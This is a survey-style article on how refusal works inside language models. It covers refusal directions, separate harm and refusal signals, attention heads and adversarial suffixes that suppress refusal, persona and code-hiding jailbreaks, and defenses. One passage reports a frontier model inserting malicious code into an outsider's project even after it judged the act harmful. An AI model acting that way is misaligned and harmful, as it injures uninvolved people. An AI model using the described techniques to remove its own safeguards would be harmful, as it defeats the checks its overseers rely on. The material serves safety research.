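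The two kinds of refusal separated most sharply in the last layers. In those layers, the shared direction favored words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words about availability, such as "presently", from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues describe a process they call "commit-then-specify", in which a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing and later layers specify whether the reason is missing knowledge or a rule.

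The second half of that description needs qualifying, because a model must detect that a character is invented or a phone number is private before it has a reason to refuse. The asymmetry between the probes was also already present in early layers. So the late layers probably prepare the stated reason rather than work it out for the first time. On this reading, different judgments about content feed into a common refusal step, and some information about which judgment was made remains and shapes the reply.

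Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added ambiguous questions to the comparison. For example, they asked when the film *Casino Royale* came out, which has several answers, and when the 2006 film came out, which has one. In Qwen3-4B, adding or subtracting the direction for ambiguity, missing knowledge or harm affected the other kinds of refusal too. Directions from closely matched pairs had larger effects than directions from unrelated datasets, which suggests that poorly matched prompts had weakened the signal.

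### Several directions for one kind of refusal

Even refusals of harmful requests may involve more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimization to search for vectors that induce refusal when added and prevent it when removed, with little effect on harmless requests. They found whole cones of such vectors. A cone built on perpendicular vectors b₁ to bₙ contains every combination

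r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models all had refusal cones of up to five dimensions. As the dimension grew, more of the sampled vectors worked poorly, especially in small models.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction could weaken another in later layers, even when the two were perpendicular. They therefore defined a stricter test of independence, in which removing either direction must leave the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer tested. Several directions nearly passed this test and still controlled refusal. In Gemma-2-2B, removing more of these directions together prevented more refusals, and removing four or more prevented more than removing the ordinary difference-in-means direction.

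Wollschläger and colleagues provide the best evidence here for separate refusal mechanisms, but an optimizer can find vectors that work even if the model doesn't normally use them. They also trained every vector on the same target replies, which came from models steered with the ordinary refusal direction, and they acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

A single direction can be enough to control refusal even when a model has many usable ones. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, looked for the smallest number of directions that can reliably both cause and stop a behavior. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and different extraction methods found distinct directions that worked about equally well.

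Refusal on instruction was harder to control. When Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse everything and then asked harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion, even five directions couldn't reliably control the refusals. This fits the earlier suggestion that Llama-2 has a second way to refuse, by following its system prompt. But one direction was still enough when the models were told to refuse only harmful requests. The comparison is also imperfect, because the researchers extracted the safety directions from prompts and the general ones from written replies.

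A more direct challenge comes from *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026), which tested reasoning models from the Qwen3 family. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models answered with harmful information. The ranges cover several ways of finding the directions.

| Model | Unmodified | One direction removed | Five directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
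| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73–80% | 79–94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 45–52% | 56–92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 2–23% | 34–73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 0–6% | 12–19% |

Removing random directions had no effect on the two largest models. One direction is clearly not enough for them, but even five don't account for most refusals in the 14B model. Size alone can't be the reason, because Arditi and colleagues succeeded with one direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Adding the second direction caused some refusals but soon made the output nonsensical, and adding the later ones had almost no effect. Winninger doesn't know whether this reflects the structure of refusal or a mistake in the implementation, and warns that the scores depend heavily on the model used as a judge.

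### Refusal in written reasoning

Reasoning models can also carry a refusal in the text they write before answering. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal under different conditions, using 100 harmful requests that the model had always refused.

| Written reasoning | Steering during the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
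| Original, kept fixed | Yes | 39–43% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Written anew under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Written earlier under steering | No | 48% |

The original reasoning helped the model refuse, since steering worked much better without it. This is probably because the answer depends on the model's earlier text, so reasoning against a request can restore the signal that steering removes. Reasoning can also weaken refusal. In the last row, altered reasoning led the model to answer nearly half of the requests without any steering of the answer itself.

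These results show that refusal can persist outside the activations being steered, in text that the model has already written. They don't show that refusal needs several directions, because one direction reversed 94% of refusals when it also acted on the reasoning. Yang and colleagues noticed that ethics was prominent in the original reasoning and absent from the steered reasoning, but they didn't test whether the sentences about ethics caused the refusals, and they studied only one model.

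Itai and colleagues found that steering in Qwen3-4B followed nearly the same pattern across layers and strengths whether reasoning was on or off. The correlation between the two modes was 0.94 for appropriate refusals and 0.93 for over-refusals. This is consistent with the 94% result if their vectors also acted while the model wrote its reasoning, which seems likely.

### What each side can claim

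Many kinds of refusal seem to share a component, and one direction is often enough to control refusals of harmful requests. This supports the single-mechanism view, but it doesn't show that the model uses only that direction or has only one reason to refuse. There is also evidence for several mechanisms, since refusals differ internally depending on why the model refuses, and removing one direction sometimes leaves many of them in place. But low cosine similarity between refusal directions is not enough to establish separate mechanisms, and neither is a refusal that survives an incomplete removal.

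Most of the models in these comparisons have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Winninger's results suggest that larger reasoning models may behave differently. The interventions are also much stronger than anything in normal use. The main steering experiment made Gemma refuse nearly every harmless request, which no ordinary prompt does.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether text alone could influence one of their independent directions. They searched for strings to append to harmful requests, and found some that greatly reduced the direction's presence in the activations and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. An adversary without access to the weights may therefore be able to influence such a direction. But the search also rewarded strings that made the model begin its reply by complying, so it's unclear how much of that success came from suppressing the direction.

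## Recognizing harm and acting on it as separate steps

When an attack lowers the refusal signal, the model may no longer recognize the request as harmful, or it may recognize the harm and answer anyway. The refusal direction alone doesn't show which has happened, because researchers find it by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. To separate harm from refusal, they need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

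### Two signals at two positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds of exception and compared the model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template tokens that close the user's turn. At each position, they formed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster each exception was closer to.

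At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered tended to lie closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the harmless one. At the end of the template, both kinds of request instead lay with the requests that received the same response.

The result at the end of the template is expected, because the model computes the first word of its reply from that position. The result at the end of the instruction is more informative, because harmless requests that models refuse often sound dangerous. A signal that reacted only to alarming words would probably have grouped these requests with the harmful ones.

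The difference between the two clusters' averages at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet adding either direction made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can still act through the same mechanism, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing would lead to different words.

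They appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answer is therefore a word of agreement for a harmful request and a word that resembles a refusal for a harmless one. The table shows the examples from their conference slides.

| Request in the question | Answer without steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
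|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes a model refuse in an ordinary conversation but answer "Certainly" here, so the direction changes the model's answer about whether the request is harmful rather than simply promoting the words of a refusal. With the refusal direction added, the model answered that a request to make a bomb could not cause harm. If that direction represented harm, adding it should have reinforced the original answer, "Certainly". The cake example tells us less about the refusal direction, because "No" is both the original answer and a refusal-like word.

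This helps explain why Gemma 7B generated text describing yoga as dangerous after Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction. If Gemma works like the models that Zhao and colleagues tested, the added direction probably triggered the refusal directly, and the model then generated a justification for it.

The harm signal also proved harder to remove than refusal. When Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful instructions, the harm signal stayed largely unchanged. Some jailbreaks similarly lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal remained high.

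### Heads that attacks silence

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for the attention heads through which successful attacks act. They took the refusal direction r from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of Llama-2-7B, and worked backward to estimate how much each earlier head contributes to it. A head multiplies whatever it copies by a fixed matrix W, and for any input x

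(Wx) · r = x · (Wᵀr)

The vector Wᵀr therefore shows which inputs would push the head's output along r. Repeating this step through the layers gives each head its own version of the refusal direction. A head's score is the dot product of its version with its output near the end of the prompt, and a high score means the head pushes toward refusal. The calculation leaves out the MLPs, which can also contribute to the refusal signal.

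Yin and colleagues recorded scores for harmless requests, for harmful requests that the model refused, and for jailbreak versions of those same harmful requests that succeeded. To compare two groups, they estimated how the scores s were distributed in each and measured the overlap:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(s), p₂(s)) ds

Suppose that scores can only be low, medium or high. If harmless requests get these scores 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and harmful requests get them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, the overlap is 10% + 30% + 10%, or 0.5. Yin and colleagues counted a head as responding to harm if its scores for harmless and harmful requests overlapped by less than 0.5. They sorted these heads by what successful attacks did to their scores.

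| Effect of successful attacks on the score | Llama-3-8B (416 heads examined) | Llama-2-7B (480 heads examined) |
|---|---|---|
| Little change | 80 | 43 |
| Lower | 21 | 20 |
| Higher | 17 | 19 |

Most of the heads with lowered scores are in the first four layers, while those with raised scores are mainly in the middle layers. The sizes of these groups depend heavily on the cutoff. In Llama-3-8B, a cutoff of 0.4 gives 7 lowered and 8 raised heads, and a cutoff of 0.6 gives 45 and 51. The samples are also small because they include only the attacks that turned a refusal into an answer, 378 on Llama-2-7B and 176 on Llama-3-8B out of about 10,000 attempts.

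To test whether silencing these heads can cause a jailbreak, Yin and colleagues pushed the heads' outputs away from refusal on harmful requests that contained no attack text. The table shows the resulting attack success rates and those from a small follow-up on Llama-3-70B.

| Model | No intervention | 8 heads | All heads with lowered scores | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | about 0% | 95.0% | 99.5% (21 heads) | 4.0% |
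| Llama-2-7B | about 0% | 81.6% | 83.7% (20 heads) | 10.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | about 6% | about 7% | about 98% (62 heads) | not reported |

Pushing against the refusal direction should reduce refusals to some extent, but the results with random heads show that the choice of heads matters. In the two smaller models, silencing a handful of early heads stops most refusals. In the 70B model, it took about 40 heads to reach a similar rate, although that result is based on only 40 successful attacks and 50 test requests. Yin and colleagues conclude that silencing these heads is sufficient for a jailbreak, but they leave open whether real attacks also work in other ways.

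### What remains active during an attack

Yin and colleagues interpret the heads that stay active as evidence that the model still represents the harm. To find out what drives these heads, they divided each head's score among the prompt's tokens. The words of the original request affected the lowered and raised heads about equally. The difference came from the attack's own text, which shifted the typical lowered head by about −1.5 standard deviations and the typical raised head by about +1.5.

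This weakens the case that the heads whose scores rose preserve a judgment of the request. Those heads may be reacting to the style of a jailbreak, a content-agnostic cue that would still be useful for a detector. The heads whose scores barely changed are better evidence, since they make up 68% of the harm-responsive heads in Llama-3-8B and 52% in Llama-2-7B.

But even these heads may not track harm separately from refusal, because Yin and colleagues measured everything along the refusal direction. In Llama-3-8B, they took that direction from layer 12. *HARC* found that the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model, are most similar at around the same layer. A surviving signal at that depth could therefore represent either harm or refusal.

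Suppressing the raised heads also had a modest effect. Successful attacks alone lowered average head activity in the later layers by 28% in Llama-3-8B and 44% in Llama-2-7B, compared with the same requests without an attack. Suppressing the raised heads as well lowered the remaining activity by 14% and 18%, respectively. These averages ignore the sign of each score, so a strong push away from refusal also counts as activity.

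### Reading the signal

If a harm signal survives an attack, a developer with access to the activations can read it even when the model doesn't act on it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from their harmfulness clusters. On harmful prompts that had persuaded Qwen2 to comply, the detector was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

Yin and colleagues' detector averages the strongest signals from a broad set of heads, without training a classifier. They rated it by macro-F1, which penalizes both missed harmful prompts and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On one attack benchmark, using Gemma-2B's refusals to detect harmful prompts scored 0.270, while reading its activations scored 0.976. Across ten benchmarks, the detector scored 0.888 on Llama-3-8B, slightly above the best guard model they tested (0.880), but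 only 0.752 on Llama-2-7B. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, which tracks how the harm signal changes from layer to layer, also reports better jailbreak detection than the guard models tested (98.4 against 96.9 out of 100).

So the activations contain information that the replies don't reflect, though much of it may be fairly crude. Yin and colleagues also tried their detector on harmless prompts that safety systems tend to refuse. On Llama-3-8B, it wrongly flagged about 58% of them, compared with the roughly 67% that the model itself refused. A detector that tracked what each request would lead to should do much better. Since the signal was often wrong too, over-refusal isn't always a failure to act on a correct judgment.

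A signal that reliably detects harmful prompts may be a poor tool for controlling the model's response. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied an attack that supplies the opening of the model's reply. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a monitor reading the harm signal caught every attacked harmful prompt without a false alarm. Adding the harm direction to the activations restored refusals for 71 to 83% of harmful prompts at best, but the model then also refused 40 to 50% of harmless ones. The monitor only has to compare prompts, whereas adding the same vector to every prompt makes the harmless ones look harmful too.

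### When recognition itself fails

In the cases that Zhao and colleagues emphasize, the model registers the harm but doesn't act on it. *HARC* shows that some attacks prevent the model from registering it. The paper extracts a harm direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template, and measures both during three kinds of successful attack. One gives the model a persona without restrictions, one rewrites the request in different terms, and one hides it inside a programming task. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with unattacked requests for comparison.

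| Prompt | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Both low |
| Harmful request, no attack | High | High | Both high |
| Persona attack | High | Low | Both high |
| Rewritten request | Lower than for harmless requests | High | Both high |
| Request hidden in code | Low | Low | Both moderate |

The persona attack fits the account of Zhao and colleagues, because it lowers refusal but leaves the harm signal in place. Hiding the request in code is different, because the model processes the prompt almost as if it were harmless. Linking recognition to refusal can't help if the model doesn't recognize the harm. After *HARC* trained models to link the two signals, hiding the request in code remained the hardest attack to stop.

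The most puzzling results came from the rewritten requests, whose harm signal was even lower than that of harmless prompts. The researchers attribute this to wording that resembles educational or safety-minded text. The lower score may also be partly correct if a rewritten request really asks for something milder. But the refusal signal was high and the model answered anyway, which conflicts with the simple picture that a strong enough refusal signal always produces a refusal. This refusal signal was measured at layer 27 of 32, in the late range that Arditi and colleagues excluded from their search, so it may influence the reply less than the one they studied.

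The harm signal came back during the reply. *HARC* measured it with new directions extracted from the first 32 tokens of harmful, harmless and refused replies. After the persona and rewriting attacks, both signals were about as strong as in other harmful replies, and after the code attack they were weaker but still visible. The researchers conclude that the model recognizes harmful content as it writes it, but too late to change how it responds.

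That conclusion may be too strong. A direction that separates harmful replies from harmless ones will respond to harmful text whether or not the model has assessed the consequences. The researchers also measured each kind of prompt at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the recovery look as large as possible. Still, the result means a monitor could catch some attacks during the reply that it would miss in the prompt.

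The attacks differed less clearly in Qwen2.5-7B, where the persona and rewriting attacks left moderate to high levels of both signals. The code attack again looked much like a harmless prompt. Across five model families, the harm and refusal directions were consistently distinct during the reply but varied in how distinct they were in the prompt. The separation Zhao and colleagues found may therefore be clearer in some models than others.

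### A persona that stops refusals

Refusal can also fail after the model has computed both signals. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* extracted a direction for a compliant persona by comparing activations under instructions to be compliant and instructions to be the opposite. Adding this direction at layer 20 cut the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5-7B.

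Llama complied less often than the fall in its refusals alone would suggest. Only 42% of its replies were real compliance, and another 56% were incoherent or otherwise degraded.

The researchers intervened at layer 20, so they couldn't have changed what the model had computed about the prompt in earlier layers, including any recognition of harm. They didn't measure the harm signal directly, but their intervention must have changed how later layers used the earlier results.

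They then tried to restore refusals. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 left Llama's refusal rate at 2.6%, while adding it at layer 22 raised the rate to 42.8%, and at layers 22 and 24 to 65.5%. Removing the persona direction was more effective.

| Llama-3.1-8B with the persona direction added at layer 20 | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|
| No further change | 1.6% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% |
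| Persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% |
| Random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% |

The recovery at layer 20, which the paper highlights, mostly shows that the researchers can undo their own change, because they removed the vector where they had just added it. Removal at layer 18 had to fail because the vector wasn't there yet. Layer 22 is a fairer test because two layers had already processed the altered activations. Removing the persona direction there still restored most refusals, while removing a random direction restored none. Qwen showed the same contrast at that layer, with 75.7% against 32.3%.

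The researchers describe the persona as a gate in the late layers that determines whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed. The layer-22 result supports this, but they added the vector only at layer 20, so the experiment doesn't show that personas normally act that late. The experiment also required access to the activations, while the persona attack in *HARC* used only text. That attack may have worked differently, because it lowered the refusal signal itself instead of blocking a signal that was already high.

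### Whether an ignored judgment is still a judgment

A frontier model has also shown a gap between judgment and action. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project run by someone outside the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it still attacked in every run. Five of the six other models they tested showed a similar gap, though for some it depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

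The evidence in this comparison consists of the models' actions, answers and written reasoning, so it shows nothing about their internals. Nobody had asked for a refusal or used a jailbreak. A model may have formed its judgment only when asked for it. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found the harm signal in the same prompt that the model went on to answer.

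The harm signal has a better claim to be called a judgment than information the model never uses, because it usually affects the reply. Changing it changes what the model says about a request and whether the model refuses. A classifier can extract a great deal of unused information from a model's activations, and calling all of it judgment would make the word meaningless. The harm signal loses its influence under attack, but people, too, sometimes do what they have judged to be wrong.

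It is less certain that the signal depends on the consequences of fulfilling the request. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, harmless requests that the model refused mostly clustered with other harmless requests, which suggests some dependence. But the detector that Yin and colleagues built raised many false alarms, which suggests that the dependence is limited, at least for signals read along the refusal direction.

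A model's refusals are content-specific only if its internal judgment of harm affects its reply. The persona attack in *HARC* could use text alone to keep even an accurate judgment from affecting the reply.

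## How attention can be drawn away from a harmful request

Text added after a harmful request can stop a model from refusing, even though it can only change how later positions use what the model has already computed about the request. Researchers have studied this mostly with adversarial suffixes, which are apparently meaningless strings found by automated search and appended to a request.

### The competition for attention

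The model computes the first word of its reply at the last token of the chat template. The template tokens after the user's message are the same in every conversation, so information about a particular request can reach them only through attention heads, either directly from the request or through tokens in between.

At the final token, each head compares a query vector q with a key vector k(i) from every token i up to that point. If these vectors have d entries, the score for token i is

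s(i) = q · k(i) / √d

The head converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

w(i) = exp(s(i)) / (exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(n)))

The attention weights add up to 1, so when one token gains weight, others lose it. Suppose that a request and the text added after it have the same number of tokens, and ignore the rest of the prompt. If every request token scores 2 and every added token scores 0, the request gets e² / (e² + 1), or 88% of the attention. If the added tokens score 4 instead, the request gets e² / (e² + e⁴), or 12%, although its own scores haven't changed.

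Adding more tokens also lowers the request's share of attention. If the added tokens score 0 but outnumber the request's tokens ten to one, the request's share falls to 42%, even though each of its tokens still gets more than seven times the weight of an added one.

Each attention head distributes its attention separately, so a suffix can draw attention away from the request in some heads but not others. This may explain how a jailbroken model can stop refusing and still answer the question, which it couldn't do if it had lost all information about the request. The heads that carry the refusal signal may attend too little to the request, while other heads still pick up its topic. The suffix's tokens can also carry information about the request to later tokens, and the reply's tokens can attend to the request directly.

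### Eight heads in a small model

Arditi and colleagues examined how one adversarial suffix interferes with the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their 13 models. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one unchanged, with the suffix, and with random text of the same length. At the last token, the signal along this direction was high for the unchanged requests and stayed high with random text, but with the suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests. The longer prompt alone therefore doesn't explain the drop.

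The researchers then picked the eight attention heads whose outputs pushed most strongly toward refusal on harmful requests. These heads normally attended to the request. When the suffix was present, they shifted their attention to it and contributed much less to the refusal signal.

This is what we would expect if the suffix were outcompeting the request for attention in those heads, but the researchers only observed the heads and didn't intervene on their attention. Yin and colleagues later showed that silencing certain heads can stop refusals, but not that suffixes silence them by taking their attention. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that studying one suffix in one model can't fully explain how such attacks work.

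### Testing the route from suffix to template

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, intervened directly on this route. They studied about 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, taken from 300 runs, including intermediate steps, of a widely used search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Some worked on many more requests than others.

Using attention knockout to stop the template tokens from attending to the suffix made the attacks ineffective. Part of this result is unavoidable, because the suffix can influence the first word of the reply only through the template tokens. With a complete block, the model chooses that word almost as if the suffix weren't there. Later words can still attend to the suffix directly, but this wasn't enough to produce a jailbreak.

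In the opposite test, they took activations at the template tokens from successful attacks and patched them into runs that would otherwise have failed, which restored the jailbreak. Together, the two tests suggest that these attacks need this route and that the information it carries can be enough for them to succeed.

### The dominance score

Attention weight doesn't fully measure a token's influence, because the head multiplies each weight by a vector v(i) that it copies from the token. A token with 90% of the weight and a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a token with 10% of the weight and a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5.

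Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measure how strongly the suffix contributes to what the template tokens receive, and call this its dominance. What a template token receives through attention is a sum, which splits into parts from different stretches of the prompt:

y = w(1)v(1) + … + w(n)v(n) = y(request) + y(suffix) + y(rest)

A dot product with the total then shows how much one part contributes to it:

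contribution of the suffix = y(suffix) · y

In two dimensions, suppose the request contributes (1, 2), the suffix contributes (4, 0) and the rest contributes nothing. The total is (5, 2). The suffix scores 4 × 5 + 0 × 2 = 20, and the request scores 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 9. A part scores highly if its contribution is large and points in roughly the same direction as the total, so a part whose vectors are short or cancel out scores poorly however much attention weight it receives.

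The GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other suffixes in the comparison, so adding text to the end of a prompt doesn't by itself explain their strong influence on the template tokens. The knockout and patching results matter because the dominance score doesn't show what later layers do with the information.

### Why some suffixes work on many requests

Dominance also helped predict a suffix's universality, meaning how many harmful requests it works on. The correlation was 0.55 in Gemma2-2B and 0.62 in a Qwen2.5 model.

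If one suffix gets a model to answer requests about malware, fraud and weapons, most of which weren't used to find it, the suffix must exploit something the requests share rather than their details. Information from all of them reaches the reply through the same template tokens, where the refusal signal is similar for many kinds of harm. A suffix that takes over at these tokens doesn't have to be tailored to the topic, because it attacks the content-agnostic step that carries a result to the point of decision.

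The correlation could have other explanations. Many of the suffixes are successive versions from the same run, so they aren't 1,200 independent cases. The search has also had longer to improve later versions, which might make them both more dominant and more universal without one causing the other.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that doesn't rely on attention measurements. For each of four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't made for. This gave 990,000 combinations per model. Some suffixes failed on their original request but worked on others.

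For each combination, the researchers measured how far the suffix pushed the activations away from refusal:

push = (component along the refusal direction without the suffix) − (component with it)

With the other measured factors at their averages, increasing this push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in Llama-3.2-1B and by 21 to 37 in the other three models. A separate analysis tested whether a suffix works better on requests that resemble the original one. Increasing the similarity of meaning, as measured by an independent text model, by one standard deviation raised the odds by only 4 to 25%.

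These results support the idea of a shared target, though the push is less informative than the weak effect of similarity. The refusal direction controls refusal, so we would expect a suffix that stops refusals to lower the signal along it. But a suffix that relied on the topic should have worked best on similar requests. The request still mattered, since in three of the four models, requests that initially produced a stronger refusal signal were significantly harder to jailbreak.

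*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* links the loss of attention to the drop in the refusal signal. An attention sink is a token that draws a disproportionate share of attention from later tokens, as punctuation and the first token of a prompt often do. Suffix tokens also tend to become sinks, and their effect on later activations lowers the refusal signal, with the reduction accumulating across layers. Amplifying these sinks' influence made attacks more successful, while damping it cut attack success by up to 84%.

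This suggests that a suffix can lower the refusal signal in two ways. It can draw attention away from the request, so that less of the signal gets through, and it can add a contribution of its own that points away from refusal. Attention weights show only the first effect.

### Other attacks

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, looked for the same shift in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each attention head, they computed

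attention rate = (attention to the request with the added text) / (attention to the request alone)

In Gemma-2-9B, the median rate was about 0.8 at the start of a GCG search and about 0.3 at the end. The suffix stayed the same length throughout, so its length can explain the initial drop to 0.8 but not the further drop to 0.3. The other three models showed the same pattern.

The researchers also tested an attack that wraps the request in a rewritten scenario and another that puts a series of example exchanges before it. They replaced different amounts of each attack's text with a meaningless placeholder. The more of the original text remained, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received.

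The results for these two attacks are harder to interpret because both put text before the request, which, unlike a suffix, can change how the model reads the request itself. The loss of attention might be a side effect of that change. Hu, Chen and Ho measured only attention weight in all three attacks, so they don't show that the lost attention carried information the model needed in order to refuse.

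Text that the model writes itself can have a similar effect. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu et al., 2025) found that long reasoning about something harmless weakens the refusal signal in Qwen3-14B and reduces the model's relative attention to a harmful request.

The suffix results can't be assumed to hold for every jailbreak, because different kinds of attack leave different traces inside the model. *MechAudit-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 attacks in five open models. The attacks came from eight categories, including meaningless suffixes, persuasion, encoded requests and poisoned documents. A classifier given only the models' activations identified the category of an unfamiliar attack with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

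Different classes of jailbreak may still have something in common. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports that a vector extracted from one class can make very different classes less effective. But it suggests that they all work by making the prompt seem less harmful to the model, which could happen without reducing attention to the request. The attack in *HARC* that hid requests in code showed that a model can fail to recognize the harm, leaving no judgment to carry to the end of the prompt.

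### Defenses that act on attention

If suffixes work by dominating the template tokens, reducing that dominance should restore refusals. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this in three cases, and attack success fell from 60% to 9%, 16% and 24%. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by at most 2.2 points. The 60% depends on the mix of attacks they chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often suffixes normally work. The relative reduction is more meaningful. Attack success fell by more than half in every case, which adds to the evidence that dominance helps cause the jailbreaks.

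Hu, Chen and Ho change the softmax competition instead. They divide all the scores for the prompt's tokens by a number T smaller than 1, which widens the gaps between them. This helps the request only in heads where it already has the higher score. In the example above, T = 0.5 turns scores of 2 and 0 into 4 and 0, which raises the request's share from 88% to 98%, but it turns scores of 2 and 4 into 4 and 8, which lowers the request's share from 12% to 2%.

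The researchers argue that an attack can fail if attention concentrates on either the request or the attack text. In the first case, the model refuses. In the second, it may lose track of the request and fail to give a useful harmful answer.

The table shows results on attacks that had all succeeded without the defense. The preference scores measure how often a judge model chose the tested model's replies over those of an older OpenAI model on 805 ordinary prompts.

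| Model | Attack success with the defense | Preference score without the defense | Preference score with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

The defense works unevenly, and three-quarters of the attacks on Mistral still succeeded. A lower success rate could mean that the model began to refuse or that it merely lost track of the request. Only a return to refusing would support the view that the attacks had worked by drawing attention away from the request. The test includes several types of attack, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those of Ben-Tov and colleagues.

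*AttentionSwitch* (2026) learns which attention heads to adjust and by how much, rather than applying the same change to every head. One version adjusts a fifth of the heads and uses only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts for training.

### Access to the model

Anyone who can send text to a model can use an adversarial suffix. The suffix shifts attention while the model processes the prompt, without changing the weights. Finding a suffix is harder, because the GCG search used in most of these experiments requires access to the weights.

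An attacker may be able to do that search on a different model. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tested suffixes optimized on 20 open models. When Mistral-7B had no special defense, 36% of the suffix attacks from other models succeeded against it. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore doesn't fully protect it, though suffixes transfer unevenly. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made for Qwen2.5-3B very rarely succeeded on Llama-3.2-1B, while those made for Llama-3.2-1B worked better on Qwen2.5-3B.

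Wertheizer and colleagues reduced the 36% to 1.1% by training Mistral to represent harmful requests differently from how another model does. On Llama-3-8B, the same kind of training reduced the success rate of an attack that reframes a request's meaning only from 50% to 42%. This is further evidence that stopping suffix attacks doesn't stop jailbreaks in general.

The experiments on attention to the request cover models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Çakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) found that smaller models remained vulnerable to suffixes while larger ones resisted them. The computing budget was limited, so a more extensive search might find suffixes that work on the larger models.

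## Refusals that depend on the first words, the template or the answer format

Whether a model refuses a request can depend on how its reply begins, what information it has stored at the template tokens, or whether it has to answer with a single letter. When one of these factors prevents a refusal, the model may have complied without evaluating the content, or despite having evaluated it.

### The first words of the reply

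The stock phrases that open refusals also affect what the model writes next. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then made base models start their replies with such phrases and measured how often the replies were harmful.

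| Forced opening | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

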